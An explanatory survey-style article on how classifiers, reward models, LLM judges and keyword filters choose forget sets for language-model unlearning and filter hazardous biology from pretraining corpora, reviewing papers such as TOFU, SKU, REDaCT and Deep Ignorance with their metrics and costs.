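# Using classifiers to find harmful, hallucinated or privacy-leaking samples for removal from a language model

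## What is a forget set, and why use a classifier to choose it?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a training corpus, a collection of text taken mostly from the web. These corpora run to trillions of tokens, so nobody reads one in full, and Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) note in *TOFU* how hard it is to establish what one contains. A corpus will include social security numbers, copyrighted novels, abuse, and laboratory methods that would help someone build a weapon, and a model trained on it can reproduce some of this material.

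Pretraining filtering removes unwanted text from the corpus before training starts. Unlearning changes an already trained model so that it loses specified data, knowledge or behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. Both methods require developers to first decide which texts are unwanted. In unlearning, these texts form the forget set. A second collection, the retain set, is used to preserve the model's other abilities during unlearning.

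Retraining without the forget set would be the cleanest remedy, since the new model would never have been trained on that text. Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, call this exact unlearning and set it aside as too expensive, especially when requests keep coming. They give the example of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, which gives a company 30 days to honour a deletion request. If two requests arrive 31 days apart, the company cannot wait and handle both at once. Filtering also has limits. Most people outside the developer have no say in it, and users can put hazardous knowledge back by training the model further, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *The WMDP Benchmark*. These limits have led to interest in approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to make the model behave roughly as the retrained one would have.

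### What an unlearning algorithm does with the forget set

Most methods that adjust the weights solve some version of one problem. In the notation of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model has forgotten the material in $D_f$, the retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model still does well on $D_r$, and $\gamma \geq 0$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. With $\gamma = 0$ only forgetting matters, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would count as a success. The retain set is in theory everything in the corpus outside the forget set, but in practice it is usually a much smaller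 stand-in, such as a few million words of encyclopedia text.

The algorithms differ mainly in the forget loss, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

**Gradient ascent** raises the prediction loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, because the loss has no upper limit and a sample can keep changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

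**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer, and keeps only the worse one, namely the forget sample. The loss is

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + r^\beta\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model and $\beta$ a positive setting. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards 0 as the model loses the sample: with $\beta = 1$, a text whose probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value pushes with a weight of about 0.18. Collapse can still come, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the model moves towards it exponentially more slowly.

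**Representation misdirection** (RMU) changes the model's internal representations at one layer of the network. It pushes the representation of each forget text towards a random vector $u$, scaled by a factor $c$, by minimising $\ell_f = \mathbb{E}\,\|M_\theta(x) - c\,u\|^2$, where $M_\theta(x)$ is the representation of text $x$ at that layer. The retain loss keeps the representations of the retain texts close to those in the original model.

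None of these losses includes a term for whether a text belongs in $D_f$. If a chemistry teacher's lesson plan ends up there by mistake, the algorithm treats it exactly like a recipe for nerve gas. Li and colleagues warn that their own method deletes too little or too much if the developer misspecifies the distribution to unlearn.

Their experiment also shows how much the results depend on the retain set. They used CUT, an early form of RMU, with papers from the medical database PubMed as the forget corpus for biology, passages from GitHub for computer security, and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. The accuracy of the model Zephyr-7B on hazardous-biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model also lost knowledge of introductory virology and computer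 security, which nobody had wanted to remove. Li and colleagues attribute this to the retain set, because the Wikipedia text did not specify exactly which knowledge in those fields to keep.

### Where forget sets come from

Forget sets traditionally come from requests, as when a person asks a company to delete their data or a publisher names its books. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 180 papers, separates requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget everything about an entity, such as a person or a book. Developers usually handle an entity request by gathering passages about the entity, so someone has to select texts even when the request names its target. Requesters also cannot inspect the model, and *Confess What You Know* (2026) describes requested sets that omit material the model has memorised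 or include material it never learned.

A forget set can also come from user complaints and deliberate attacks. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) applies unlearning to harmful answers, copyrighted text and hallucinations, and notes that it needs only bad examples. Users report some of these, and red teams (people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving) find more. Bad examples are far cheaper to collect than the well-written good answers that preference training requires. But they cover only what somebody happened to provoke or notice, and because they are outputs of the model, they don't identify the training texts behind them.

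Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, try to trace those texts. They compute the gradient of the bad outputs, which is the direction in which those outputs would move the weights, and look for training samples whose gradients point the same way. From the closest candidates, they pick a small subset whose gradients sum to roughly that direction. The method bases the choice on what the model does, which is an advantage over reading the text alone. But it needs access to the weights and a gradient for every sample in the corpus, which is demanding when the corpus is large, and it cannot help with filtering before there is a model.

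Experts can also assemble a forget set by hand, as Li and colleagues did with the papers behind their benchmark's questions. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes this as laborious and hard to repeat for each new field, and instead uses a language model to write textbook-style passages on the unwanted subject.

Most research papers take their forget set from a benchmark instead of choosing one. The best known benchmark is TOFU, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's de facto testbed. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. A researcher trains a model on all 4,000 pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model can only have learned about them from these pairs. MUSE, by Shi and colleagues, uses real text from the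 Harry Potter novels and BBC news articles, but it also comes with a forget set.

Using a ready-made forget set is good experimental design if the aim is to compare algorithms. In the hardest version of TOFU, the forget set contains exactly the 400 pairs that should be forgotten. The score therefore measures how an algorithm performs after a perfect selection, but not how it would perform if an automatic selector had picked 400 pairs and got 60 of them wrong. Bushipaka and colleagues call the assumption of ready-made sets "rarely realistic". To test selection as well, they mixed 100 Harry Potter samples into about 15,000 unrelated instructions and answers, with only ten of the 100 identified in advance to help find the rest.

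### What a classifier does, and what it gets wrong

A developer who wants to remove all the abusive text from a corpus has no ready-made list of it, but can label a few thousand examples and train a program to classify the rest. The program is usually an encoder classifier, a small model of the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ModernBERT) built to represent text rather than to write it. Further training on the labelled examples, known as fine-tuning, teaches it to give each text a score, for instance 0.93 for "abusive". The developer sets a threshold, say 0.8, and puts every text that scores at or above it into the forget set. To filter pretraining data, the developer follows the same procedure but discards the flagged text.

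The main alternative is an LLM judge, a large language model given the text and written instructions for grading it. A judge is much more flexible, because a developer can add a category or tighten a definition by rewriting a paragraph of the instructions, whereas an encoder needs new labels and another training run. But an encoder is cheaper to run, which matters when there are billions of texts to score. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard tasks, and the small models matched or beat the large ones while being much faster and costing much less. A developer can also run an encoder in-house and keep a fixed version of it, so that the same text gets the same score next year.

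That comparison deserves some caution because newer language models have since outperformed both of the large ones, and the tasks were easy. They involved deciding whether a film review is favourable, which section a news story belongs in, or what sort of thing an encyclopedia entry describes, all of which can be answered from the text. Whether a statement is false, or whether a name and address belong to a private person, may depend on facts that are not in the text and that fine-tuning on its wording cannot supply.

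So the classifier will make mistakes, and there are two ways for it to do so. Suppose a developer runs it on 1,000 texts which people have already labelled by hand, 100 of them as belonging in the forget set:

| | Belongs in forget set | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 870 | 890 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unwanted, here 80 out of 110, or 73%. Recall is the share of unwanted texts that the classifier flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of all other texts that it flags by mistake, 30 out of 900, or 3.3%. In this invented example, one text in ten is unwanted. If unwanted texts were rarer, the same recall and false positive rate would give a lower precision.

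Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. A higher threshold will usually keep more of the 30 texts that don't belong in the forget set, but miss more than 20 of those that do. In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) choose the threshold with the lowest false positive and false negative rates on a separate set of labelled examples. (The false negative rate is the share of texts belonging in the forget set that the classifier misses.) This is reasonable if both mistakes are equally bad, but often they aren't. Someone removing instructions for nerve agents may gladly lose a few harmless chemistry pages, while someone removing rude language probably shouldn't lose much harmless text at all.

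### Classifiers that screen prompts

Liu and colleagues use a classifier to screen users' prompts, which is easy to confuse with selecting a forget set. Their method, ECO, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A RoBERTa model or a small Llama model estimates the probability that each prompt concerns the forbidden subject. If that probability reaches the threshold, the system corrupts the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model, and the model answers as though it had little information about the subject. All other prompts pass through unchanged.

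GUARD, by Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), also begins with a prompt classifier. When the classifier flags a prompt, the system finds the most similar answer in the forget set, extracts its key phrases and stops the model from generating them. On the smallest TOFU task, with Llama2-7B, GUARD left the model's utility score unchanged at 0.6239, whereas gradient ascent lowered it to 0.5990.

Qiu and colleagues count such systems as inference-time unlearning. In the stricter sense they unlearn nothing, because the knowledge stays in the weights and anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the screen. ECO is therefore designed for models that users can reach only through a chat window or a programming interface. Mistakes are also less serious with prompt screening, since a wrongly flagged prompt spoils one answer and the developer can correct the threshold the same day. Unlearning a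 wrongly flagged training text may alter the weights permanently. Prompt screening still requires choosing a forget set, because Liu and colleagues train their classifier on a forget set and a retain set. For hazardous knowledge, they used a synthetic substitute because the real forget set was off limits until the evaluation.

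## How does a classifier turn prompts and answers into a forget set?

In April 2024, Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed using classifiers to choose the forget set in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They wanted a model to stop giving harmful, hallucinated or privacy-violating answers, and they tested the idea on the chatbot ChatGLM2 and on OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion weights and was small for the time. Their procedure is an early and very direct version of the idea, which makes it useful for seeing what each step assumes.

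### From a scored pair to a fine-tuned model

The process starts with a collection of pairs, each with a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the prompt is a question about whether Henri Leconte or Jonathan Stark won more Grand Slam tennis titles, and the answer contains the false claim that Leconte won eleven. The pairs can come from the model's training corpus or from public datasets. Chen and colleagues consider it secondary whether the model trained on them.

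An evaluator chosen for the problem then scores each pair. For harm, the evaluator is OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*, a DeBERTa model that gives a prompt and answer a single quality score. For hallucination, it is a BERT-type version of Vectara's *hallucination evaluation model*, which checks whether one text supports another. Low scores are bad on both scales, so a pair enters the forget set when its score falls below the threshold.

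Fine-tuning follows, with a separate loss for each of three kinds of sample. The negative samples are the pairs in the forget set. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta; x, y) = -\,\text{CrossEntropy}(M_\theta(x), y),$$

where $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for the prompt. Lowering this loss makes the bad answer less likely, so this is gradient ascent in different notation. (Chen and colleagues write that they maximise the loss, but their update rule minimises it, and only minimising it has the intended effect.)

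Gradient ascent gives the model nothing to say in place of the bad answer, and the positive samples are meant to fix that. A function $\phi$ turns each text in a collection of good answers into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the target $C$:

$$C = \frac{1}{|D_{good}|}\sum_{t \in D_{good}} \phi(t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{align} = \|\phi(f_\theta(x)) - C\|^2.$$

The second loss shrinks as the model's new answer $f_\theta(x)$ moves towards that average. This means nobody has to write a correct answer for every wrong one, which would be slow for thousands of factual questions. But an average of many good answers doesn't answer any particular question. For hallucinations, Chen and colleagues aim only for neutral replies such as "I don't know", and the model's new answer to the tennis question is an apology and a request for more context.

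The normal samples are ordinary questions and answers that serve as a retain set. For these samples, the loss measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the original model. To save time, training gives a sample minimal weight once the model has met the goal for that sample, and stops when the model has met the goal for every sample. Chen and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes about 1% as long as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual form of preference training, and half as long as Yao and colleagues' method.

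### Results on ChatGLM2 and OPT-1.3B

The harmful pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of risky questions with answers labelled as safe or unsafe. The hallucination pairs came from HaluEval, which includes both false and correct answers. Normal text came from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and BookCorpus, a collection of books. Chen and colleagues averaged each metric over 50 randomly chosen samples. They compared unlearning with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model trains on safe or correct answers.

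| Model | Version | "Harmful score", harmful prompts (higher is better) | "Harmful score", hallucination prompts (higher is better) | Perplexity, normal prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | Original | −5.82 | −1.70 | 1.18 |
| | Unlearned | 0.15 | −0.13 | 1.17 |
| | Fine-tuned | 1.08 | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| OPT-1.3B | Original | −4.52 | −2.88 | 3.14 |
| | Unlearned | −0.31 | −0.12 | 4.43 |
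| | Fine-tuned | 0.24 | −0.21 | 3.13 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference model, and the last column comes from the harm experiment. Unlearning raised the scores on harmful prompts by 4 to 6 points, which is too much to be chance in a sample of 50. ChatGLM2 stayed fluent on normal questions, but OPT-1.3B became less fluent, with its perplexity rising by 41%. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the loss of ordinary performance as minimal. Ordinary fine-tuning scored better than unlearning in three of the four comparisons and caused no such loss of fluency. The main argument for unlearning is therefore that it takes fewer resources.

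The metric in the hallucination column is also called a "harmful score", and five of its six values are negative. According to Vectara's *HHEM v2*, the hallucination model that the company released in November 2023 gives scores between 0 and 1, so these numbers can't be its raw output. They look like reward model scores. If so, the experiment shows that people would probably prefer the new answers, but not that those answers contain fewer false statements.

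Chen and colleagues also leave out most of what a reader needs to judge the selection. They set a threshold for each evaluator but don't report either value. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation*, a page of the company's documentation, suggests 0.5 as a starting point for its score, but OpenAssistant offers no fixed cut-off for the reward model. Chen and colleagues don't report how many pairs the evaluators flagged, or how many of those were flagged correctly. Both datasets come with labels, so comparing these with the flags on the stored answers would have given precision and recall for both evaluators with little extra work.

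The paper has no detector for privacy leaks, although its abstract names privacy as one of three aims. The third experiment concerns knowledge instead. In one version, both models first learn some specific information and then have to unlearn it, and the share of answers that leak it falls from 100% to 0% for both. That is a good result, but the researchers already knew which information to remove, so the experiment doesn't test whether a classifier could pick out an address or a medical record among ordinary text.

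### Why a low reward need not mean harm

A reward model is a strange choice for a harm detector because its single score combines harm with other faults. OpenAssistant trained this one to predict which of two answers a person would judge better, using comparisons of answers to questions, summaries, synthetic instructions and Anthropic's dialogues about helpful and harmless behaviour. An answer can score low because it is cruel or dangerous, but also because it is vague, badly written or off topic.

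Suppose someone asks how to ruin a neighbour's lawn, and the model replies that the sky is blue. The reply is harmless but useless, so a reward model would probably give it a low score, which would send it to the forget set. Clear instructions for killing the grass might well score higher, because they answer the question.

The scale causes a second problem. Reward models usually learn from the assumption that, for a prompt $x$, people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

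$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If we added 3 to the score of every possible answer to one prompt, all the predictions would stay the same. So this kind of training doesn't settle which score counts as bad in absolute terms, and a score of −4 may be poor for one prompt and normal for another. The model card is consistent with this, since it proposes finding toxic replies "via ranking": its example compares a friendly reply and an insult to the same person just out of jail. A forget set built with a single threshold compares answers to different prompts, which is a harder use of the same number.

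The model is far from reliable even at ranking. OpenAssistant reports that the model picked the preferred answer in 69.25% of Anthropic's pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Some of the errors probably reflect disagreement among the people who made the choices. A third-party model card, *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, quotes a score of 36.7 for the same OpenAssistant model on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a newer test on which guessing would get 25.

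Yao and colleagues instead used this reward model to measure how useful a model's answers to normal questions were. They measured harm with a separate moderation model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. On TruthfulQA questions, which are harmless, the reward model gave the original OPT-1.3B an average score of −3.60. After fine-tuning on BookCorpus, the average fell to −5.26, presumably because training on books had made the model worse at answering questions. This is lower than the −4.52 that Chen and colleagues report for the same model's answers to harmful prompts.

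The two experiments used different prompts and perhaps different sampling settings, so the comparison is rough. In a test with 200 prompts, Yao and colleagues also saw the average rise by 0.6 after one unlearning run on OPT-1.3B, which they attributed to the randomness of sampling. Still, a threshold of −4 would clearly separate the answers poorly. It might catch a good share of the harmful ones, but it would probably also catch most of the merely bad ones from the fine-tuned model.

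### Stored answers and live outputs

When an evaluator scores a prompt-answer pair, the answer can be either a stored answer or a live output. A stored answer comes with the dataset, and a person or another model may have written it. A live output is one that the model under repair has just generated from the prompt. A forget set built from stored answers lists bad texts, while one built from live outputs lists bad behaviour of this particular model.

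Chen and colleagues don't make clear whether the classifier scores the answers in the dataset or the answers the model generates. They describe scoring the dataset's questions and answers when they introduce the framework, but in the experiments they say the reward model assesses "the model's outputs". They also note that a model won't produce harmful information for every sample in a harmful corpus, and that the task is to extract only the samples that need unlearning. That remark makes sense only if the classifier scores generated answers, but the negative loss works on either kind.

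Yao and colleagues work with stored pairs of prompts and answers, such as those from user reports and red teaming. For their experiments they use the pairs that PKU-SafeRLHF labels harmful, so they do not need a classifier to select them. The prompt does not have to be in the training corpus, and the answer does not have to come from the model. They treat each pair as an example of a general concept, such as harmfulness, and hope that making the model forget these examples will also change its answers to similar prompts.

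In the harm experiments, the effect of unlearning spread beyond the forget set. The share of harmful answers from OPT-1.3B fell from 47% to 1% on prompts in the set and from 53% to 3% on prompts outside it. However, the new answers to harmful prompts were mostly blank or nonsense.

The original model gave harmful answers to only 47% of the prompts in that test, although every prompt came from a pair with a harmful stored answer. The rates for OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 with 7 billion weights were 52.5% and 54%. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) found rates of 54% to 57% for three models on the same dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge instead of a moderation model. So a forget set built from stored answers would contain roughly twice as many pairs as one built from these models' own answers.

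The extra pairs can change the weights a great deal, even when the model would never have given the stored answers. For a token to which the model gives probability $p$, the loss $-\log p$ changes with the token's raw score at a rate of size $1-p$. Gradient ascent therefore pushes with a strength of 0.99 against a token that had a 1% chance of appearing, but only 0.1 against one that had a 90% chance.

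Suppressing a stored answer also doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone. When Yao and colleagues applied gradient ascent to OPT-1.3B, the loss on harmful samples rose to about 60 after about 200 batches, high enough that the model should almost never have produced those exact answers. But it still insulted people, using different words. The harmful answers stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when the model returned nothing but blanks.

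Live outputs avoid some of this, but the same prompt can get a harmless answer now and a harmful one later, because language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. If a model answers a prompt harmfully one time in five, a single attempt will miss the problem 80% of the time, and ten independent attempts will still miss it about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$). Each attempt requires generating another answer, and the forget set goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

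Whether to classify stored text or the model's live outputs depends on what needs to be removed. If a publisher wants a novel removed, the target is the stored text, including any chapters the model failed to recite when tested. If the developer wants the model to stop insulting people, live outputs are much more relevant. Pretraining filtering can only use stored text, because there is no model yet to produce outputs.

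### Forgetting what the model never learned

Liu, Dou and colleagues also accept forget samples from outside the training data. Their reason is practical: no one could find a forget set that covers all the harmful material on which a large model has trained. Their method, SKU, takes harmful pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and first trains a copy of the model to be worse. The copy learns the harmful answers, learns to give other harmful answers to the same prompts, and drifts away from the original on normal prompts. The method then subtracts the change in the weights:

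$$\theta_u = \theta_o - (\theta_{bad} - \theta_o),$$

where $\theta_o$ is the original model, $\theta_{bad}$ the copy and $\theta_u$ the result. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, the share of harmful answers to prompts in the forget set fell from 57% to 3%, and perplexity on normal prompts rose from 19.84 to 24.86. Gradient ascent got the harmful share down to 2% but drove perplexity above 1,000.

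This stretches the meaning of unlearning. If none of the forget set was in the training corpus, exact unlearning just repeats the original training, so by that standard the model should not be edited. Yao and colleagues accept this and say they are not trying to match a retrained model. Liu, Dou and colleagues still describe retraining as the ideal baseline, which doesn't fit easily with a forget set from outside the corpus. Both methods suppress a kind of behaviour, using the forget set as a sample of it. Where a pair came from therefore matters less than whether it is a good example, which makes the selection more important.

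The evaluators also differ in what they count as a good example. The GPT-4 judge in SKU follows written rules with 21 worked examples, which class a blank reply, a harmless but irrelevant reply and a refusal all as harmless. A reward model would probably rate a refusal well above a blank reply. Swapping one evaluator for the other would produce a different forget set from the same answers and the same stated goal.

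### A detector for reasoning traces

Since these experiments, many models have begun to write out a chain of reasoning before the answer, and that reasoning can reveal what the answer withholds. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes two attempts from 2025 to deal with this. The benchmark R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with reasoning added, showed that a model can state the forgotten fact in its reasoning and then give an evasive answer. R²MU, which changes the weights, removed the facts, but when Maccoby and Wang tested it on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model, at least 95% of the forget-set prompts ended in broken or endless reasoning.

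Their own system, published in October 2026, checks live outputs sentence by sentence instead of changing the model's weights. The checker, a RoBERTa classifier with 125 million weights, reads the user's question, up to two earlier sentences and the sentence under test, since a sentence like "He was born there" means little by itself. If the predicted probability of a leak exceeds 0.5, the system cuts the reasoning just before the first leaking sentence, inserts a short series of learned embeddings that steer the model towards a refusal, and lets the model continue. It repeats this up to three times, then checks the final answer.

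The classifier's training labels come partly from an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each fictional author in the forget set, the judge has a list of facts the model should forget. It breaks each sentence into separate claims, discards any claim that already appears in the question, and looks for the rest in the list. For example, if the question is who wrote *Crimson Horizon*, the judge ignores a repeat of the title but flags the name Evelyn Desmet as a leak. The judge labels every text twice, and a person settles the disagreements. Maccoby and Wang tell the judge to err on the side of flagging, because a missed leak harms the detector more than a false alarm, which a reviewer can remove.

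Two other groups of sentences automatically get the label "no leak": reasoning about authors the model should remember, and refusals. Refusals often repeat an author's name and would otherwise set off the detector that produced them. Using both a judge and a classifier is sensible because the judge, which takes more compute, runs only once, in advance, while the classifier does the checking for every user. The classifier added 5.9% to response time on forget-set prompts and 0.8% on the others.

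Unlike Chen and colleagues, Maccoby and Wang publish their threshold and test the detector separately. On the largest forget set, the detector caught the leak in time in 398 of 400 reasoning traces, a recall of 99.5%, with no false alarms. They also show that below a threshold of 0.5 the detector starts to flag harmless sentences and the model becomes less useful, while above 0.9 the detector misses a large share of the leaks.

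These figures are excellent, but the task was easy. The 400 traces are the whole forget set, including those the detector was trained on. Every author in the test data also appears in the training data, which suits a system that has to recognise known people but tells us little about how it would handle unfamiliar material. The forget set was also given in advance, with a list of facts, so the detector enforces a choice someone else made. A classifier looking for harm in a corpus has no such list to learn from.

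A better test used indirect questions, which Claude wrote by combining facts from several of the original questions. The unmodified model leaked something in every reply. With the detector in place, no final answer leaked on any of the three forget sets. The reasoning still leaked slightly, with forgetting scores of 0.921 out of 1 on the smallest set and 0.990 on the other two.

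## How are whole pretraining corpora scanned?

A pretraining corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, far more than the few thousand prompts and answers in a typical unlearning experiment. Developers can reduce the computation needed by scanning in stages, with a fast test that clears most of the text and a slower, more accurate one for the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe such a pipeline in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They removed text on hazardous biology from a corpus of about 410 million web documents, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remainder, and compared them with a model trained on the full corpus.

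Their target is what they call biothreat proxy knowledge. This means biology that is close to what someone would need for a weapon, but harmless enough to discuss in published research. The WMDP benchmark of Li and colleagues provided both the test questions and the labelled examples, which were 24,453 hazardous papers and 66,360 papers on general biology. ("Hazardous" here always has this proxy sense.)

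Hazardous science is fairly easy for a classifier to detect because it has a specialised vocabulary, it comes from a small part of the corpus, and the subject of a text is usually clear from the text itself. Deciding where hazardous biology begins is harder. O'Brien and colleagues adopted WMDP's boundary and acknowledge that a developer with a real product would have to settle many grey areas. Their labels and test questions also share a source, because WMDP's hazardous papers include those used to write its questions. The filter may therefore perform better on WMDP than it would on hazardous biology in general.

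### A keyword list, then ModernBERT

The first stage checks each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms. To build the list, the language model Llama 3.3 70B read 15,231 of the hazardous papers and extracted terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then checked whether each term by itself was relevant to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues also dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. A document with fewer than two of the remaining terms goes into the training corpus without further filtering. This stage cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents using only text search on ordinary processors.

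The remaining 8.42% can go to the second stage, a ModernBERT-Large classifier with 395 million weights. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 documents from three sources:

| Source | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with labels from WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions of papers | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

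The dataset includes rewritten papers and web documents because the WMDP examples are almost all scientific papers. A classifier trained only on those might learn to recognise the style of a journal article and miss the same information in a lecture or a news story. So a smaller Llama model rewrote papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. All versions of a paper stayed on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the classifier couldn't score well by recognising papers it had already seen. The harmless examples also include WMDP's texts on computer security, economics, physics, chemistry and law.

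ModernBERT can process 8,192 tokens at a time, and many documents are longer. The pipeline cuts these into chunks, scores each chunk and flags the whole document if any chunk's score exceeds the threshold, which gives a long document more chances to be flagged by mistake.

The threshold is only 0.0105, so the pipeline removes a document if the classifier gives any of its chunks about a 1% or higher chance of being hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues set it this low because they wanted to err on the side of removing too much. It removed about 5% of the documents in the last part of training, whereas a threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

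### What the scan cost

Running both stages over the whole corpus took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. Including preparation, the filtering used 0.83% as much compute as training the language model. About two thirds of the filtering compute was spent using Llama to label web documents and write the synthetic examples. Running ModernBERT on the flagged documents took 29%, and training it took 2%.

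The keyword stage may not have been needed to make the scan practical. By the usual rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per weight, so running ModernBERT on all 550 billion tokens would have taken about 1.4% of the training compute. The keyword list saved roughly 1% of the training compute, but it meant that the classifier was never run on the 92% of documents that the list had cleared. For a larger model, the saving would be an even smaller share of the training compute, because scanning the same corpus takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained.

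### How accurate were the two stages?

On held-out documents from WMDP and their rewritten versions, the keyword stage had a precision of 58% and a recall of 98%. When O'Brien and colleagues added the web documents that Llama had labelled, precision fell to 44% while recall stayed at 98%.

The way those web documents were collected explains the fall. Llama labelled only documents that the keyword list had already flagged, so every harmless one counted as a false positive and no hazardous one could count as a miss. The 98% recall therefore mostly reflects how the list performs on papers like those from which Llama had drawn the keywords, and is little evidence of what the list missed among the documents it cleared. The list could have missed a blog post that explained a hazardous technique in everyday words, and this test would not have revealed the mistake.

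Llama's labels also allow a rough estimate of precision on real web text. Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents across the training, validation and test sets and judged 8,538, or 11%, hazardous. If the sample was typical and the labels were right, nearly nine in ten of the web documents removed by keywords alone were harmless. This precision is far worse than either published figure because the published test sets contain a much larger share of hazardous papers than the web does.

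ModernBERT was meant to keep those harmless documents in the corpus, but O'Brien and colleagues strangely don't report its precision or recall, even though they measured the keyword stage on a test set of 30,330 labelled documents. The amount of text removed gives only a weak check. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, close to the roughly 0.96% we'd expect if Llama's labels were right (11% of 8.42%). So the classifier probably learned to flag about as many documents as Llama would, but not necessarily the same ones. At a threshold of 0.0105, it must have removed many documents that it scored as very likely harmless.

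### The effect on the models

Training had a main run on 500 billion tokens and a final run on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of scientific text and instructions. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data for each run with either keywords alone or keywords plus ModernBERT, and tried every combination. The setup they recommend most used keywords alone for the main run and keywords plus ModernBERT for the final run.

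| Filter in main run | Filter in final run | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords | Keywords + ModernBERT | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords + ModernBERT | Keywords + ModernBERT | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
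| Keywords + ModernBERT | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the hazardous questions. The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. In the next column, the model rates the likelihood of each answer separately, without seeing the options together, which makes elimination harder. All four filtered models score close to chance on that test, so the filtering worked. The filtered models also resisted later fine-tuning on hazardous text far better than models treated after training.

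ModernBERT's contribution is much less clear. Adding it in the final run improved MMLU by 1.6 points when the main run used keywords alone, but by only 0.75 points when the main run used both stages. The best general average, 57.88%, owes its lead almost entirely to one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. Each result comes from a single trained model, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance.

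The modest damage from keywords alone is more surprising, given how much harmless text they removed. The filtered models trained on the same number of tokens as the unfiltered one, partly by repeating documents. In the recommended setup, O'Brien and colleagues also filled the gaps in the final run with documents that the keywords had flagged but ModernBERT had approved, which kept the amount of science about the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the project, EleutherAI concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. That seems right for this target and these benchmarks, but the benchmarks would probably not detect a gap in, say, veterinary virology.

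### Filtering tokens instead of documents

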